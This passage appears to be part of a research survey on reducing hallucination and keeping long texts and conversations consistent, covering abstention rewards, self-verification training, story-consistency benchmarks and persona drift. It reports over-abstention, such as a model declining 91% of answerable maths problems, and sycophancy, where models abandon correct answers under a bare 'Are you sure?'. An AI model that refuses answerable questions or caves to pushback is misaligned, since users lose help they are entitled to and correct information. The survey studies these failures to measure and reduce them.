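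Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Error from Known Fact*, looked for faulty steps without outside documents. To learn why reasoning goes wrong, they first had a much larger model locate the faulty step whenever one of two Qwen3-4B models gave a wrong answer. If the error was factual, the larger model rewrote the step as a separate question. The small model answered that question correctly in nearly 70% of the cases with hallucinations. It had learned the fact, but something in the surrounding text caused the error, much as in knowledge overshadowing.

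An error of that kind should vary from one attempt to the next, and GRPO already produces several attempts, so the method has the model compare each reasoning step with its other attempts. A step scores +1 if another attempt implies it, −1 if the other attempt contradicts it and 0 otherwise. Attempts that reached the right answer carry more weight. Consistent steps receive more of the credit for a successful attempt, and inconsistent steps receive more of the blame for a failed one.

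The gain in factual accuracy was small. With Qwen3-4B-Base, the method scored 52.4 on the hallucination test HaluEval, compared with 51.1 for ordinary GRPO and 54.3 for a competing method that also rewards individual steps. The method also misses errors that the model makes in every attempt, because they look consistent.

### Rewarding "I don't know"

For short questions, the simplest way to avoid a false answer is to abstain. The threshold rule for test scores applies to rewards too. If a correct answer earns c, a wrong one w and "I don't know" a, answering pays when the chance of being right, p, is high enough:

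p > (a − w) / (c − w)

The reward schemes in recent studies imply very different thresholds.

| Scheme | Correct | "I don't know" | Wrong | Answering pays above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues, binary | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0% |
| Wang and colleagues, 2025 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 10% |
| Wei and colleagues, ternary | 1 | 0 | −1 | 50% |
| Chen and colleagues, binary | 1 | 1 | 0 | Never |

The reward that Chen and colleagues used did not teach the model to decline every question, although by this reasoning it should have, because training started from a model that usually answered and the KL penalty kept the trained model close to the original. Suppose that on a familiar question the original model is right 30% of the time, wrong 60% and abstains 10%. Removing the wrong answers while keeping the ratio of correct answers to abstentions gives 75% correct answers and 25% abstentions. If the original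 model is right 1% of the time, wrong 95% and abstains 4% on an unfamiliar question, the same calculation gives 20% correct answers and 80% abstentions.

The trained Qwen3-8B abstained mostly on questions it would have got wrong. On PopQA, a test that includes many obscure subjects, it abstained on 55.2% of the questions, and its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. The share of all questions it answered correctly fell slightly, from about 20% to 18%. When Chen and colleagues told it to guess anyway, it got 20.6% right, compared with 20.2% before training, so it had not forgotten the facts.

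TruthRL, the method of Wei and colleagues, uses the ternary scheme in the table. It improves on their binary scheme most clearly when the model cannot answer a question. Suppose two of eight attempts are "I don't know" and six are wrong. Under the binary scheme, all eight receive a reward of −1, so the model learns nothing from them. Under the ternary scheme, the mean reward is −0.75, so abstaining has an advantage of 1.73 standard deviations and answering wrongly has one of −0.58.

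The same reward discourages abstention when the model usually knows the answer. If four attempts are correct, two are abstentions and two are wrong, the mean reward is 0.25, so correct answers have an advantage of about 0.90, abstentions −0.30 and wrong answers −1.51.

With retrieval, Llama-3.1-8B gave these results on average over the four question sets:

| Training | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
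|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| Binary reward | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| Ternary reward | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

Per hundred questions, the ternary reward led to about eight fewer correct answers and about 29 fewer wrong ones than the binary reward. Without retrieval, the model had less information to use, and the training only made it more cautious. Wrong answers fell from 53.1% to 20.5%, while correct ones fell slightly, from 32.1% to 31.0%. A Qwen model's correct answers fell more, from 22.7% to 18.6%.

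Wei and colleagues also tried a reward of −0.5 or 0.5 for abstaining, which moves the threshold to 25% or 75%. On one question set, the rate of wrong answers was 26.9% with a reward of −0.5, 19.4% with zero and 15.8% with 0.5. They concluded that zero is best, but they scored all three versions by correct answers minus wrong ones, which also counts an abstention as zero. If an abstention were worth half a point to the user, the version trained with 0.5 would win by about 52 to 49, so the best reward depends on the intended use.

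### Over-abstention

A model over-abstains when it declines questions it could have answered. This is the usual failure of an older approach, in which developers find the questions a model gets wrong and fine-tune it to answer them with "I don't know". When Wei and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B this way on general factual questions, it declined 91% of a set of school mathematics problems, and its accuracy on them fell from 83% to 2%. TruthRL's accuracy on the same problems was 85%.

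Abstention training also makes long answers worse, because a model that refuses a whole request leaves out everything it does know about the subject. In the comparison by Luo and colleagues, this training lowered the F-score of Qwen3-8B from 65.6 to 30.2.

Self-verification training tries to make the decision more precise. Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026), in *Do I Really Know?*, fine-tuned models on written examples of checking an answer. They built each example in five steps:

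1. The model answers a question, such as which city hosted the 1992 Summer Olympics.
2. A stronger model writes a question that probes the answer, such as when Barcelona hosted the Games.
3. The model answers the new question without seeing its first answer.
4. It answers the original question again, this time with the probing question and its answer in view.
5. A judge compares the two answers to the original question. If they agree, the example ends with the answer, and if not, with "I don't know".

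The researchers kept only the examples in which the first answer was right and the two answers agreed, or the first was wrong and they disagreed. Many examples therefore contain false statements, which ordinary fine-tuning would teach the model to repeat. To prevent this, the researchers excluded the false passages from the training loss. The model still reads them as context for the later steps, so it can learn how to respond to a mistake without learning to make it. A stricter version excludes everything up to the end of the last false passage.

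The table gives results on TriviaQA for Gemma-2-9B. Knowledge probing is a form of the older approach, and the self-verification figures are for the stricter version.

| Training | Correct | Wrong | Needlessly declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.0% | 22.0% | – |
| Knowledge probing | 64.3% | 6.9% | 13.4% |
| Self-verification | 74.7% | 10.0% | 4.5% |

Self-verification keeps many more correct answers than knowledge probing but also allows more errors. When each error loses one point, self-verification scores about 65 and knowledge probing about 57. The two are almost level when each error loses three points, and knowledge probing is ahead when each loses nine. Altinisik and colleagues ranked the methods by a score that balances accuracy on attempted questions against needless refusals, which is more suitable for a quiz than for a medical service.

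Skipping the false passages had mixed effects. For Gemma-2-9B, correct answers rose from 70.5% to 74.7%, but wrong ones also rose from 6.6% to 10.0%, so the model mostly just answered more questions. Gemma-3-12B improved more clearly, as its wrong answers fell from 10.1% to 7.2% with no loss of correct ones.

Self-verification carried over to new questions better than knowledge probing did. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts, Gemma-2-9B with knowledge probing declined more than half of the questions it could answer. With self-verification, it declined only about a fifth of them, but a smaller share of the answers it gave were correct (56% against 65%).

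The training examples worked less well on other models. After training on examples that Gemma-2-2B wrote, Qwen2.5-3B abstained on 4.0% of questions, the same as before. Each model family may therefore need its own examples. The tests covered only short factual questions.

Even well-trained abstention can depend on the wording of the prompt. Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on data in which half the prompts told it to say "I don't know" when a question had no answer. When they removed that instruction from the test prompts, the model identified none of the unanswerable questions. They recommend putting the instruction in the system prompt, the text a developer places before every conversation. Tests that always include the instruction, as the PopQA test did, may overestimate how often a model abstains in ordinary use.

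### Training on edited answers

Imitation works better when the errors are removed from the answers first. Luo and colleagues split a model's written reasoning into steps, checked the claims in each step against search results and labelled the step as reliable or unreliable. GPT-5 then rewrote the final answer, removing or softening claims from unreliable steps. In a sample of 1,000 answers, this raised the average VeriScore from 68% to 80%. They then trained the model to write both the labels and the edited answer, so that it could label its own steps without a search.

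This raised the average F-score of Llama-3.1-8B from 61.5 to 71.8 and that of Qwen3-8B from 65.6 to 69.1, which were larger gains than either reward produced in the same comparison. Imitation had failed in Chen and colleagues' study because even the best complete answers contained errors, whereas the training answers here contained fewer errors and no new facts.

Gong and colleagues used similar editing to let the user choose how accurate an answer should be. Their method, factuality-controlled generation, creates several versions of the same biography, each for a different required share of correct claims. GPT-4 splits the original into claims, and the model being trained gives each claim a confidence score, the probability it assigns to "True" when asked whether the claim is true or false. The program repeatedly deletes the claim with the lowest score until the required share of the remaining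 claims is correct according to Wikipedia. GPT-4 then joins those claims into a paragraph.

Suppose a biography makes five claims with these scores:

| Confidence | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |

Its precision is 60%. To reach a level of 0.7, the program deletes only the last claim, which leaves three correct claims out of four. To reach 0.8, it also has to delete the next two claims, one of which is correct, because the false claim with a score of 0.80 ranks above the correct one.

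The researchers fine-tuned Mistral-7B on 3,302 such examples and tested it on biographies of 183 other people. The table gives the share of biographies that met each level.

| Method | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No level requested | 15.9% | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Level requested, no training | 14.8% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| Level requested, after training | 18.7% | 12.6% | 23.6% |

Asking the untrained model for more accuracy did not help. Training helped, but more than three quarters of the biographies still missed the requested level. At the 0.8 level, the gain over the untrained model with no level requested was about five people.

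The figures also show that the model meets the 0.9 and 0.8 targets more often when asked for 1.0 than when asked for those levels. A biography with no errors meets every level, so asking for 1.0 meets the 0.9 target at least 23.6% of the time, while asking for 0.9 meets it only 12.6% of the time. One possible reason is that the program stopped deleting as soon as a training biography reached its target level. A model that imitates those examples has no margin, so a single extra error puts it below the target. A developer could test this by using a stricter cutoff to build the examples for each level.

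The wording of the request may add to the problem. The model was asked for information it was, say, 90% confident in, a level that applies to each claim separately. But in the training data and the tests, the level was the share of correct claims in the whole biography.

Gong and colleagues also report that their model is more informative than the prompted one at the same accuracy, but they define informativeness in two ways. In the introduction, they count correct claims relative to the length of the text, while in the evaluation section they count all claims, true or false. The comparison still has some value under the second definition, because at equal precision, more claims also means more correct ones. But it does not show that the text contains more correct claims for its length, and by their own account the difference between the two models is not large.

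For now, conformal filtering is the better choice for users who need a guaranteed level of accuracy. Factuality-controlled generation avoids the extra filtering step, but it offers no such guarantee, and its tests cover one small model writing biographies in English.

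## Keeping a long document consistent with itself

Coherence has two parts, and an evaluator can test each one. First, no passage contradicts an earlier one. Second, the text stays on its subject and finishes what it starts. A novel fails the first test if a detective's eyes change from blue to green, and the second if the detective receives a threatening letter that never comes up again.

Most of the research uses fiction. A story's facts exist only in the story, so an evaluator can check them without outside evidence.

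### Why models lose the thread

Wyatt, Joshi and Salim (2025), in *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation*, trace much of the problem to writing one token at a time. The model picks each token because it continues the existing text well, so it can write a good opening without settling how the story ends. It also can't revise an early passage to suit a later one. If chapter 2 gives a character's age as 34 and chapter 5 gives it as 43, the model writes chapter 6 from a text that contains both.

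Models look ahead a little. Wyatt and colleagues cite an experiment on GPT-J-6B in which researchers predicted the next two or three tokens from the model's internal states. Planning a plot requires looking much further ahead.

Models also use distant text poorly, even when all of it fits in the prompt. Gemini 1.5 found more than 99% of the facts that testers hid in long documents, yet models still struggle to write coherent summaries of such documents. Finding a fact on request is easier than noticing, while writing a scene, that a fact from nine chapters earlier matters. Context-aware decoding strengthens the influence of a supplied passage, but someone must first identify the relevant passage.

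The work of staying consistent also grows faster than the text. Each new statement has to agree with every earlier one, so n statements form n(n − 1)/2 pairs that could conflict. Going from 100 statements to 1,000 raises the number of pairs from 4,950 to 499,500.

### ConStory-Bench

*Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo et al., 2026) tested more than 30 systems on ConStory-Bench, a set of 2,000 prompts that ask for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words. Some prompts give only a premise, while others ask the model to continue an opening, expand an outline or write what happens between a given beginning and ending.

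The benchmark sorts errors into 19 types under five headings: timeline and plot, characterisation, world-building, factual detail, and narrative style. A judge, o4-mini, looks for them in four steps:

1. It reads the story once for each heading and extracts passages that might conflict.
2. It compares the passages in pairs and labels each pair consistent or contradictory.
3. For each contradiction, it quotes both passages, explains the conflict and names the error type.
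4. It writes the results in a standard format that gives the position of each quotation.

Longer stories offer more chances for error, so the main score is the consistency error density:

density = errors / (words / 10,000)

A system's score is the average density of its stories. The table shows a selection of systems, including LongWriter-Zero, a model trained to write at length, and DOME, which writes from an outline and stores facts in a graph.

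| System | Average words | Errors per story | Error density |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 9,050 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8,929 | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3-32B | 6,237 | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| LongWriter-Zero | 13,393 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4o | 1,241 | 0.09 | 0.71 |
| DOME | 8,399 | 0.84 | 1.03 |
| MiniMax-M1-80k | 1,442 | 0.38 | 3.45 |

GPT-5 and GPT-4o made the same number of errors per story, but GPT-5 wrote seven times as much. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence of how the best current models perform.

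The most common errors were in factual detail and in timeline and plot. Prompts that gave only a premise usually led to more errors than other types of prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had an error density of 0.67 when given only a premise and 0.39 when continuing an opening.

Li, Guo and colleagues say that contradictions cluster between 40% and 60% of the way through a story, but the average positions they report are somewhat earlier. These fall between 34% and 49% for six of the seven error types they list, and at 12% for the seventh, a confused narrative perspective. If two conflicting statements fell at random points in a story, the later one would come two thirds of the way through on average. The errors may come earlier than that because stories introduce most of their facts early, or because the judge misses more errors in the later chapters.

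Errors also tended to occur where the model was less certain of the next token. The measure of uncertainty is entropy, in bits:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of the i-th candidate token. An even choice between two tokens has an entropy of 1 bit, and an even choice among four has 2 bits. In a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, entropy averaged 1.14 bits over whole stories and 1.28 in the passages with errors. In a Qwen3 model with 4 billion, the averages were 1.07 and 1.28. The paper recommends entropy as an early warning, but such small differences between averages don't show that a threshold would separate errors from sound passages. Entropy is also high at harmless points, such as the choice of a new character's name.

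### How extra length lowers the score

Suppose a 6,000-word story contains three errors, a density of 5 per 10,000 words. If the model adds 6,000 words of scenery that no later passage could contradict, the density falls to 2.5, although the three errors remain.

The method of averaging also affects the results, as it does for factual error rates. LongWriter-Zero has a higher average error density than Claude Sonnet 4.5, but dividing each system's total errors by its total words gives about 0.40 for LongWriter-Zero and 0.41 for Claude. The benchmark's second score favours length even more. It ranks the systems on each prompt by words / (1 + errors), so a 20,000-word story with two errors beats a 6,000-word story with none.

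The judge also undercounts contradictions in very long stories. Wan and Chen (2026), in *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, had a judge read complete stories of three lengths. It reported an average of 3.7 contradictions at 20,000 words, 6.8 at 50,000 and 9.3 at 100,000. The number of contradictions per word therefore fell by about half from the shortest stories to the longest. Wan and Chen attribute this drop to the judge's inability to list every contradiction in so long a text.

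They solved this by counting errors only in a window of roughly the last 10,000 words. The judge still reads the whole story but reports a contradiction only if the later of the two passages falls inside the window. The formula then uses the number of words in the window instead of the length of the story.

### Testing the judge with planted contradictions

Interpreting a judge's error count requires knowing how many errors it misses and how many it reports wrongly. Li, Guo and colleagues had a model write 200 stories with 1,000 deliberate errors in total. Their judge found 550 of them (55%), and 88% of its reports were correct. Two professional web novelists found far fewer, between 14% and 17% on average (the paper's text and table disagree). If natural errors are as easy to spot as planted ones, the true error density is about 1.6 times the reported one (0.88/0.55).

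Some of the reports may be false alarms. In one of the paper's examples, the narrator's lair lies under "a forgotten opera house", and a later passage describes a night when the opera house was full of life. The judge marks this as a contradiction, but the later passage could be a flashback. The benchmark also counts deliberate contradictions, such as a lie that the ending exposes, as errors.

Wan and Chen tested a stronger judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, by inserting pairs of explicit, contradictory statements into stories their own system had written. The second statement was always inside the final window, and the first was just before the window, halfway back or in the opening chapter. They also inserted 24 control pairs that agreed.

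| Story length | Contradictions reported as the right type | Controls reported as the targeted type |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 words | 28 of 30 | 0 of 6 |
| 20,000 words | 30 of 30 | 2 of 6 |
| 50,000 words | 29 of 30 | 2 of 6 |
| 100,000 words | 30 of 30 | 2 of 6 |

The judge reported all 120 contradictions, though not necessarily under the right type, even when about 101,000 words separated the two statements. A weaker judge in an earlier trial found 93% in the shorter stories but 53% in the longer ones, so the result does not hold for language models in general. The planted statements were also conspicuous, and a judge may well miss a subtler conflict.

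The judge reported the targeted error in 25% of the harmless control pairs and some type of error in 79%, mostly a shift in style that the inserted text had caused. With only 24 controls, the true rate for the targeted error could be anywhere from about 10% to 45%.

The judge also filed each planted contradiction under about four types of error on average. Wan and Chen give one density based on every report and another, which they call more conservative, that counts only the types of error found in a story. The second is lower, but it still counts one contradiction filed under four types as four. The densities are best used to compare methods under the same judge.

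### Planning before writing

The oldest remedy is to write an outline first. In Wan and Chen's version, the model writes a premise of about 300 words and, for longer books, then writes a synopsis and divides the book into acts. It turns this plan into a list of chapters, each with a title, a description and a target length, and writes the chapters one at a time.

An outline gives the text a structure and makes long output practical. When asked to write 10,000 words in one pass, DeepSeek-V4-Flash came within 20% of the target length on only 21% of its first attempts, compared with 74% for GPT-5.6 Luna.

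The outline does less to prevent contradictions, because the model writes it before inventing most of the details. If the model gives the heroine a scar in chapter 3, the outline won't include it when the model writes chapter 9. The usual addition is a rolling summary, which the model rewrites after each chapter and reads before the next. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's 10,000-word texts had 9.2 reported contradictions per 10,000 words when it used an outline and a summary, and 9.3 when it wrote in a single pass. For GPT-5.6 Luna, the figures were 6.7 and 8.0.

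More elaborate planning can make a long document less consistent. DOME revises its outline as it writes and keeps a graph of people and events. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, its stories had 16.8 contradictions per 10,000 words, and each story needed about 3,500 calls to the model.

### Recording the state of the story

A summary loses exact facts because the model paraphrases it again after every chapter. In one 100,000-word story, Dr. Vale gave her birth year as 1961 in chapter 13. A later summary listed her as "born approximately 1963", and chapter 38 gave her birth date as 6 February 1963.

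The system that Wan and Chen propose, NSTAgent, replaces the summary with a structured record that has three parts:

- Each character's location, goal, relationships, knowledge, possessions and condition.
- Past events that the outline does not mention and that may matter later.
- Future requirements, such as a planted clue or a promised confrontation, which stay on the list until a chapter fulfils them.

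The first two parts mainly guard against contradictions, and the third keeps track of the plot. After each chapter, the model replaces the entries for characters who have changed, adds new events and requirements, and removes the requirements it has met. It can also search or reread earlier chapters and correct a passage.

The table compares this record with a rolling summary. Both methods used the same outlines, and the figures are contradictions reported per 10,000 words.

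| Target length | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, summary | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, record | GPT-5.6 Luna, summary | GPT-5.6 Luna, record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 words | 9.2 | 6.4 | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| 20,000 words | 10.9 | 8.4 | 9.0 | 7.7 |
| 50,000 words | 11.5 | 8.9 | 9.1 | 7.7 |
| 100,000 words | 11.8 | 7.2 | 9.4 | 7.2 |

For a story of 10,000 words, the stronger model does just as well with a summary as with the record. At greater lengths, both models do better with the record, and the advantage is largest at 100,000 words. Judges' scores for writing quality were the same or slightly higher with the record, but no human readers took part.

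The record helped less with plot continuity. At 100,000 words, it lowered the density of abandoned plot elements from 1.18 to 0.85 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but only from 1.94 to 1.90 with GPT-5.6 Luna.

Wan and Chen tested the system at 20,000 words with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, removing one part at a time. Contradictions rose from 8.4 to 9.4 without the record and to 9.8 without the tools for rereading, searching and correcting. Both figures were still lower than the 10.9 with the summary.

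A story of 100,000 words cost about the same with the record ($1.32) as with the summary ($1.39). Without the provider's discount for recently processed text, it would cost $2.28 with the record. The record for one story of 110,700 words grew to about 18,500 words, and the model read it before every chapter.

A structured record preserves mistakes as well as facts. In one horror story, the model called a character Bishop Armitage in the opening chapter and Bishop Haldane four chapters later. The record then stored the name Haldane, and the later chapters followed it. NSTAgent has a tool for correcting earlier text, but the models used it only 0.1 to 2.3 times per story. It also has no step that compares a new entry with the earlier chapters.

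### Checking and repairing each scene

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConWriter*, add a check before new text can enter the record. Their system writes one scene at a time. For each scene it sets preconditions, which must hold at the start, postconditions, which the scene must bring about, and forbidden changes. It then counts the violations in the draft:

V = V_pre + V_post + V_forbid + V_other

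The last term covers broader faults, such as a break in style. The system accepts a scene only if V is zero.

Take an invented story in which Ines, a doctor, is working on an island, and a storm has stopped the ferry until Friday.

1. **Record.** After scene 4, the memory gives Ines's location as the island clinic and notes that no ferry will run before Friday.
2. **Set conditions.** Scene 5 takes place on Wednesday. The precondition is that Ines is at the clinic, the postcondition is that her brother Tomas learns his test result, and the forbidden change is that Ines leaves the island.
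3. **Draft.** The model writes, "Ines sat down at Tomas's kitchen table in Lisbon and told him the result was clear."
4. **Detect.** The sentence breaks the precondition and makes the forbidden change, but it meets the postcondition. V is 1 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 2, so the system rejects the draft.
5. **Repair.** The model receives the faulty sentence, the two broken rules and an instruction to keep the news. It writes, "Ines rang Tomas from the island clinic and told him the result was clear."
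6. **Update.** V is now zero. The memory adds that Tomas knows his result and leaves Ines's location unchanged.

The check depends on the system's memory being accurate. If the system had wrongly recorded Lisbon after scene 4, it would have accepted the first sentence and rejected the second. If a scene still fails after several repairs, the system leaves it out, which avoids a contradiction but may leave a gap in the plot.

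ConWriter also estimates the model's uncertainty about each sentence and checks the more uncertain ones more closely, which fits the entropy results from ConStory-Bench. When the provider doesn't supply token probabilities, ConWriter uses word variety and punctuation density instead, which are much cruder signs of uncertainty.

Li, Yang and colleagues tested the system on 20 ConStory-Bench prompts at each of three minimum lengths. Compared with writing the story directly, it cut error density by about half or more in every case where the model had made errors. With so few stories, these percentages are based on only a few errors. Readers can calculate how many from the published densities and lengths.

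With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the number of errors fell from about ten to one at 3,000 words and from 16 to eight at 12,000. The stories were shorter in the first case and about the same length in the second, so longer text can't explain either gain. With Qwen3.5-Plus at 3,000 words, the reported reduction is 79%, but each method made one error in 20 stories. The whole reduction comes from extra length, because ConWriter's error was in a story of about 14,000 words and the other method's was in one of about 3,000.

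At the 3,000-word setting, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's density rose from 0.13 with the full system to 0.75 without the changing memory, 0.68 without the checks and 0.55 without the uncertainty estimates. However, the reduced versions wrote about twice as many words as the full one, so a fairer comparison is with the full system at the 6,000-word setting. Its stories there had a similar length and a density of 0.30. Each part still appears to help, but by less than in the paper's comparison.

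On five of the prompts, ConWriter used 3 to 13 times as many tokens as direct writing, depending on the model. It also failed with GPT-5 at 6,000 and 12,000 words. After repeated corrections, GPT-5 either left the errors or fixed them but missed the required length.

Nobody has compared ConWriter and NSTAgent directly, and their published scores can't be used to decide which is better because the two studies used different judges, instructions and prompts. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash writing in one pass, Li, Yang and colleagues report an error density of 0.66 at 12,000 words, while Wan and Chen report 6.2 at 10,000 words even when they count only types of error. ConWriter's checks would address NSTAgent's main weakness if they compared each new entry with the earlier text as well as with the memory.

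### Training for long output

Reinforcement learning can teach a model to plan and write at length without a surrounding system. Wu, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *LongWriter-Zero*, trained Qwen2.5-32B with GRPO, the algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt. They gave equal weight to three rewards:

- The length reward is 1 if the text falls within a target range, and it shrinks as the text misses the range. For a range of 2,700 to 3,300 words, a text of 1,350 words earns 0.5.
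- The writing reward comes from a model trained on human preferences, which scores fluency, coherence and helpfulness together.
- The format reward requires a planning section followed by the finished text, and it penalises repetition. Otherwise the model could reach the target length by writing nearly the same paragraph many times.

None of these rewards checks directly for contradictions. Training ran on 64 processors and allowed outputs of up to 14,000 tokens.

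Planning greatly improved quality. On a test that ranks models by how often a judge prefers their answers, the trained model scored 668 when it wrote immediately and 1,221 when it first planned in a separate section. Further pretraining on 30 billion tokens, mostly from books, reports and papers, raised the score to 1,447. Supervised fine-tuning scored 964, or 971 with the extra pretraining. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, was also the base for the writing reward model, so the two may share preferences. Human annotators also preferred LongWriter-Zero to two larger models, though they called more ties.

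These scores measure general quality. On ConStory-Bench, LongWriter-Zero had a density of 0.67, compared with 0.54 for Qwen3-32B, a model of the same size without this training. LongWriter-Zero also wrote twice as much, and the benchmark did not include the model it was trained from, so the training's effect on contradictions is unknown.

Wan and Chen included consistency in the reward when they trained a model with 4 billion parameters to use NSTAgent. A chapter of acceptable length earned

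reward = ¼C + ¼Q + ½S

where C is its consistency with earlier chapters, Q its writing quality and S the accuracy of its update to the record. A chapter of the wrong length earned nothing. After 48 training steps, contradictions in stories of 10,000 words fell from 15.6 to 12.1 per 10,000 words. This was a single run on 20 prompts, and the density had risen to 16.8 after 16 steps. Even after training, the small model made nearly twice as many errors as DeepSeek-V4-Flash did with the same system and no training, so at this length a stronger model helped more than the training did.

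## Keeping a long conversation consistent

Unlike a document, a conversation has a second speaker, who brings in new facts, doubts and requests. Some of these should change what the model says, so consistency here means changing position only for a good reason. If a user mentions that she has moved from Lyon to Oslo, the next restaurant suggestion should be in Oslo. But if she only replies "I don't think that's right" to a correct answer, the model should keep its answer.

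### Justified revision and giving in

*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) measured good and bad changes of answer separately in four small open models. Each model answered a set of questions. If an answer was right, the researchers suggested a wrong one and asked, "Are you sure?" If it was wrong, they supplied a reference note containing evidence. In a third condition, they presented the same note as the user's opinion, starting with "I think".

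| Model | Gave up a correct answer under pressure | Corrected an error after a note | Corrected an error after the note as opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.5% | 60.7% | 53.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 73.6% | 64.1% | 55.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 49.9% | 59.8% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.1% | 53.7% | 40.0% |

Neither rate is very informative on its own. On fact-checking questions, Llama-3.1-8B corrected 80% of its errors after reading the note, but it also gave up 91% of its correct answers under pressure. These questions have only a few possible verdicts, so a model that changed its answer after any reply would score well on corrections.

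Training a model to resist pressure can also make it ignore evidence. Ma and colleagues used preference optimisation to teach Llama-3.1-8B to keep its correct answers. On the fact-checking questions, the model gave in 32.9 points less often, but its rate of justified corrections fell by 53.7 points. Adding examples of justified corrections to the training data mostly solved this. The model then gave in 26.4 points less often, and its rate of justified corrections rose by 0.9 points. The combined training still did not always improve both behaviours, falling short on one to three of the four question sets, depending on the model.

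Larger models also change their answers under pushback, though less often. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a bare "Are you sure?" changed 4% to 11% of answers, and that a false counter-claim reversed 13% to 27.5% of correct ones. In reasoning models, the final answer can change while the reasoning stays right. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) describes this as the most common failure of strong reasoning models under repeated pushback. Developers should therefore compare each answer with its reasoning as well as with the previous answer.

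### Contradictions, forgotten instructions and lost personas

Drift is gradual, whereas giving in is sudden. A model can drift from its earlier statements, its instructions or its assigned persona.

A model contradicts itself if it recommends a medicine in one turn and warns against it in another without new information. It forgets an instruction if it stops following a rule that still applies. In an example from *Drift No More?* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025), LLaMA-3.1-8B had to keep each reply between 100 and 130 words, but its second reply had 170.

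A model can lose its assigned persona without contradicting its earlier statements. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a model assigned to play Ethan, who grew up in Wisconsin and works for a brewery. The model introduced Ethan as a search-and-rescue worker from the Pacific Northwest, then told a rescue story consistent with that introduction.

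### Measuring drift

Abdulhai and colleagues therefore used three measures. In each one, a judge J returns 1 if two things are consistent and 0 if they are not. For a persona P and the model's lines r₁ to r_T:

prompt-to-line = (1/T) Σₜ J(P, rₜ)

line-to-line = (1/(T − 1)) Σₜ₌₂ minᵢ J(rᵢ, rₜ), with i running over all lines before t

Q&A = (1/TK) Σₜ Σₖ J(aₖ, âₜₖ)

The first measure compares each line with the persona. The judge rejected two of Ethan's five lines, which gives a score of 0.6. The second compares each line with all earlier ones, and a line fails if it conflicts with any of them. The third uses K fixed questions about the persona, asked after every turn, and compares each answer â with the correct answer a. The questions and answers stay outside the conversation, so they cannot influence later turns.

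Line-to-line consistency scores can rise even as a model drifts from its persona. In longer conversations, two of the three models that Abdulhai and colleagues tested scored lower on consistency with the persona but higher on consistency with their own earlier lines, probably because the drifted lines agreed with one another. The fixed questions can also miss drift because the prompt for each one repeats the persona, so a model may answer correctly from that reminder even if it has drifted in the conversation itself.

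Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, asked open questions about a character's concerns, emotions and motivation, before the conversation and at intervals during it. They converted each answer to an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text, and calculated

drift = 1 − cos(first answer, later answer)

The cosine is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. It takes little compute, but it depends on topic and wording as well as meaning. "I still dread crowded rooms" and "I no longer dread crowded rooms" may have very similar embeddings even though the character's feelings have reversed, while a faithful paraphrase may look like drift. Cosine similarity can also conflict with a judge's ratings. When Dongre and colleagues reminded models of their goal, embedding similarity fell for two of three models, while the judge's ratings rose for all three.

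Judges make mistakes too. One of Abdulhai and colleagues' characters had severe imposter syndrome and said he felt that "one wrong move and everything will come crashing down". The judge marked this as out of character, although fear of exposure is typical of the condition. A program can check some rules, such as a word limit, without a judge. *ContextEcho* (2026), a test of drift in long coding sessions, combines judge-scored questions with an automatic check of a simple output rule.

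### Training with a reward for each turn

Abdulhai and colleagues also used prompt-to-line consistency as a reward. They trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to play three kinds of people: a chat partner, a student with a preferred way of learning and a patient in therapy. A larger Llama model judged whether each line fitted the persona, and the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO made consistent lines more likely.

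They compared PPO to supervised fine-tuning and to KTO, which learns from a fixed set of lines labelled good or bad. The table gives prompt-to-line consistency in new conversations.

| Role | Before training | Fine-tuning | KTO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat partner | 0.619 | 0.980 | 0.968 | 0.981 |
| Student | 0.824 | 0.826 | 0.585 | 0.994 |
| Patient | 0.657 | 0.561 | 0.339 | 0.904 |

The paper reports that inconsistency fell by "over 55%", but the 58.5% behind this claim appears to be the relative rise in the chat partner's consistency score. The share of inconsistent lines fell by 95% for the chat partner, 97% for the student and 72% for the patient. Reinforcement learning worked better than ordinary fine-tuning for the student and the patient, but the two methods worked equally well for the chat partner.

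Training slowed the patient's drift but did not stop it. Before training, consistency fell from 0.738 in 10-line conversations to 0.571 in 60-line ones. After training, it fell from 0.953 to 0.877.

These scores come from the same measure that served as the reward, so they may overstate the improvement. The judge also rated each line without the rest of the conversation, so it could not tell whether a patient sounded more hopeful because the therapist had helped or because the model had lost the persona. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that their method may penalise justified changes. The method is better suited to a simulated patient who should stay ill throughout a training exercise than to an assistant that has to learn from its user.

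### Whether drift keeps growing

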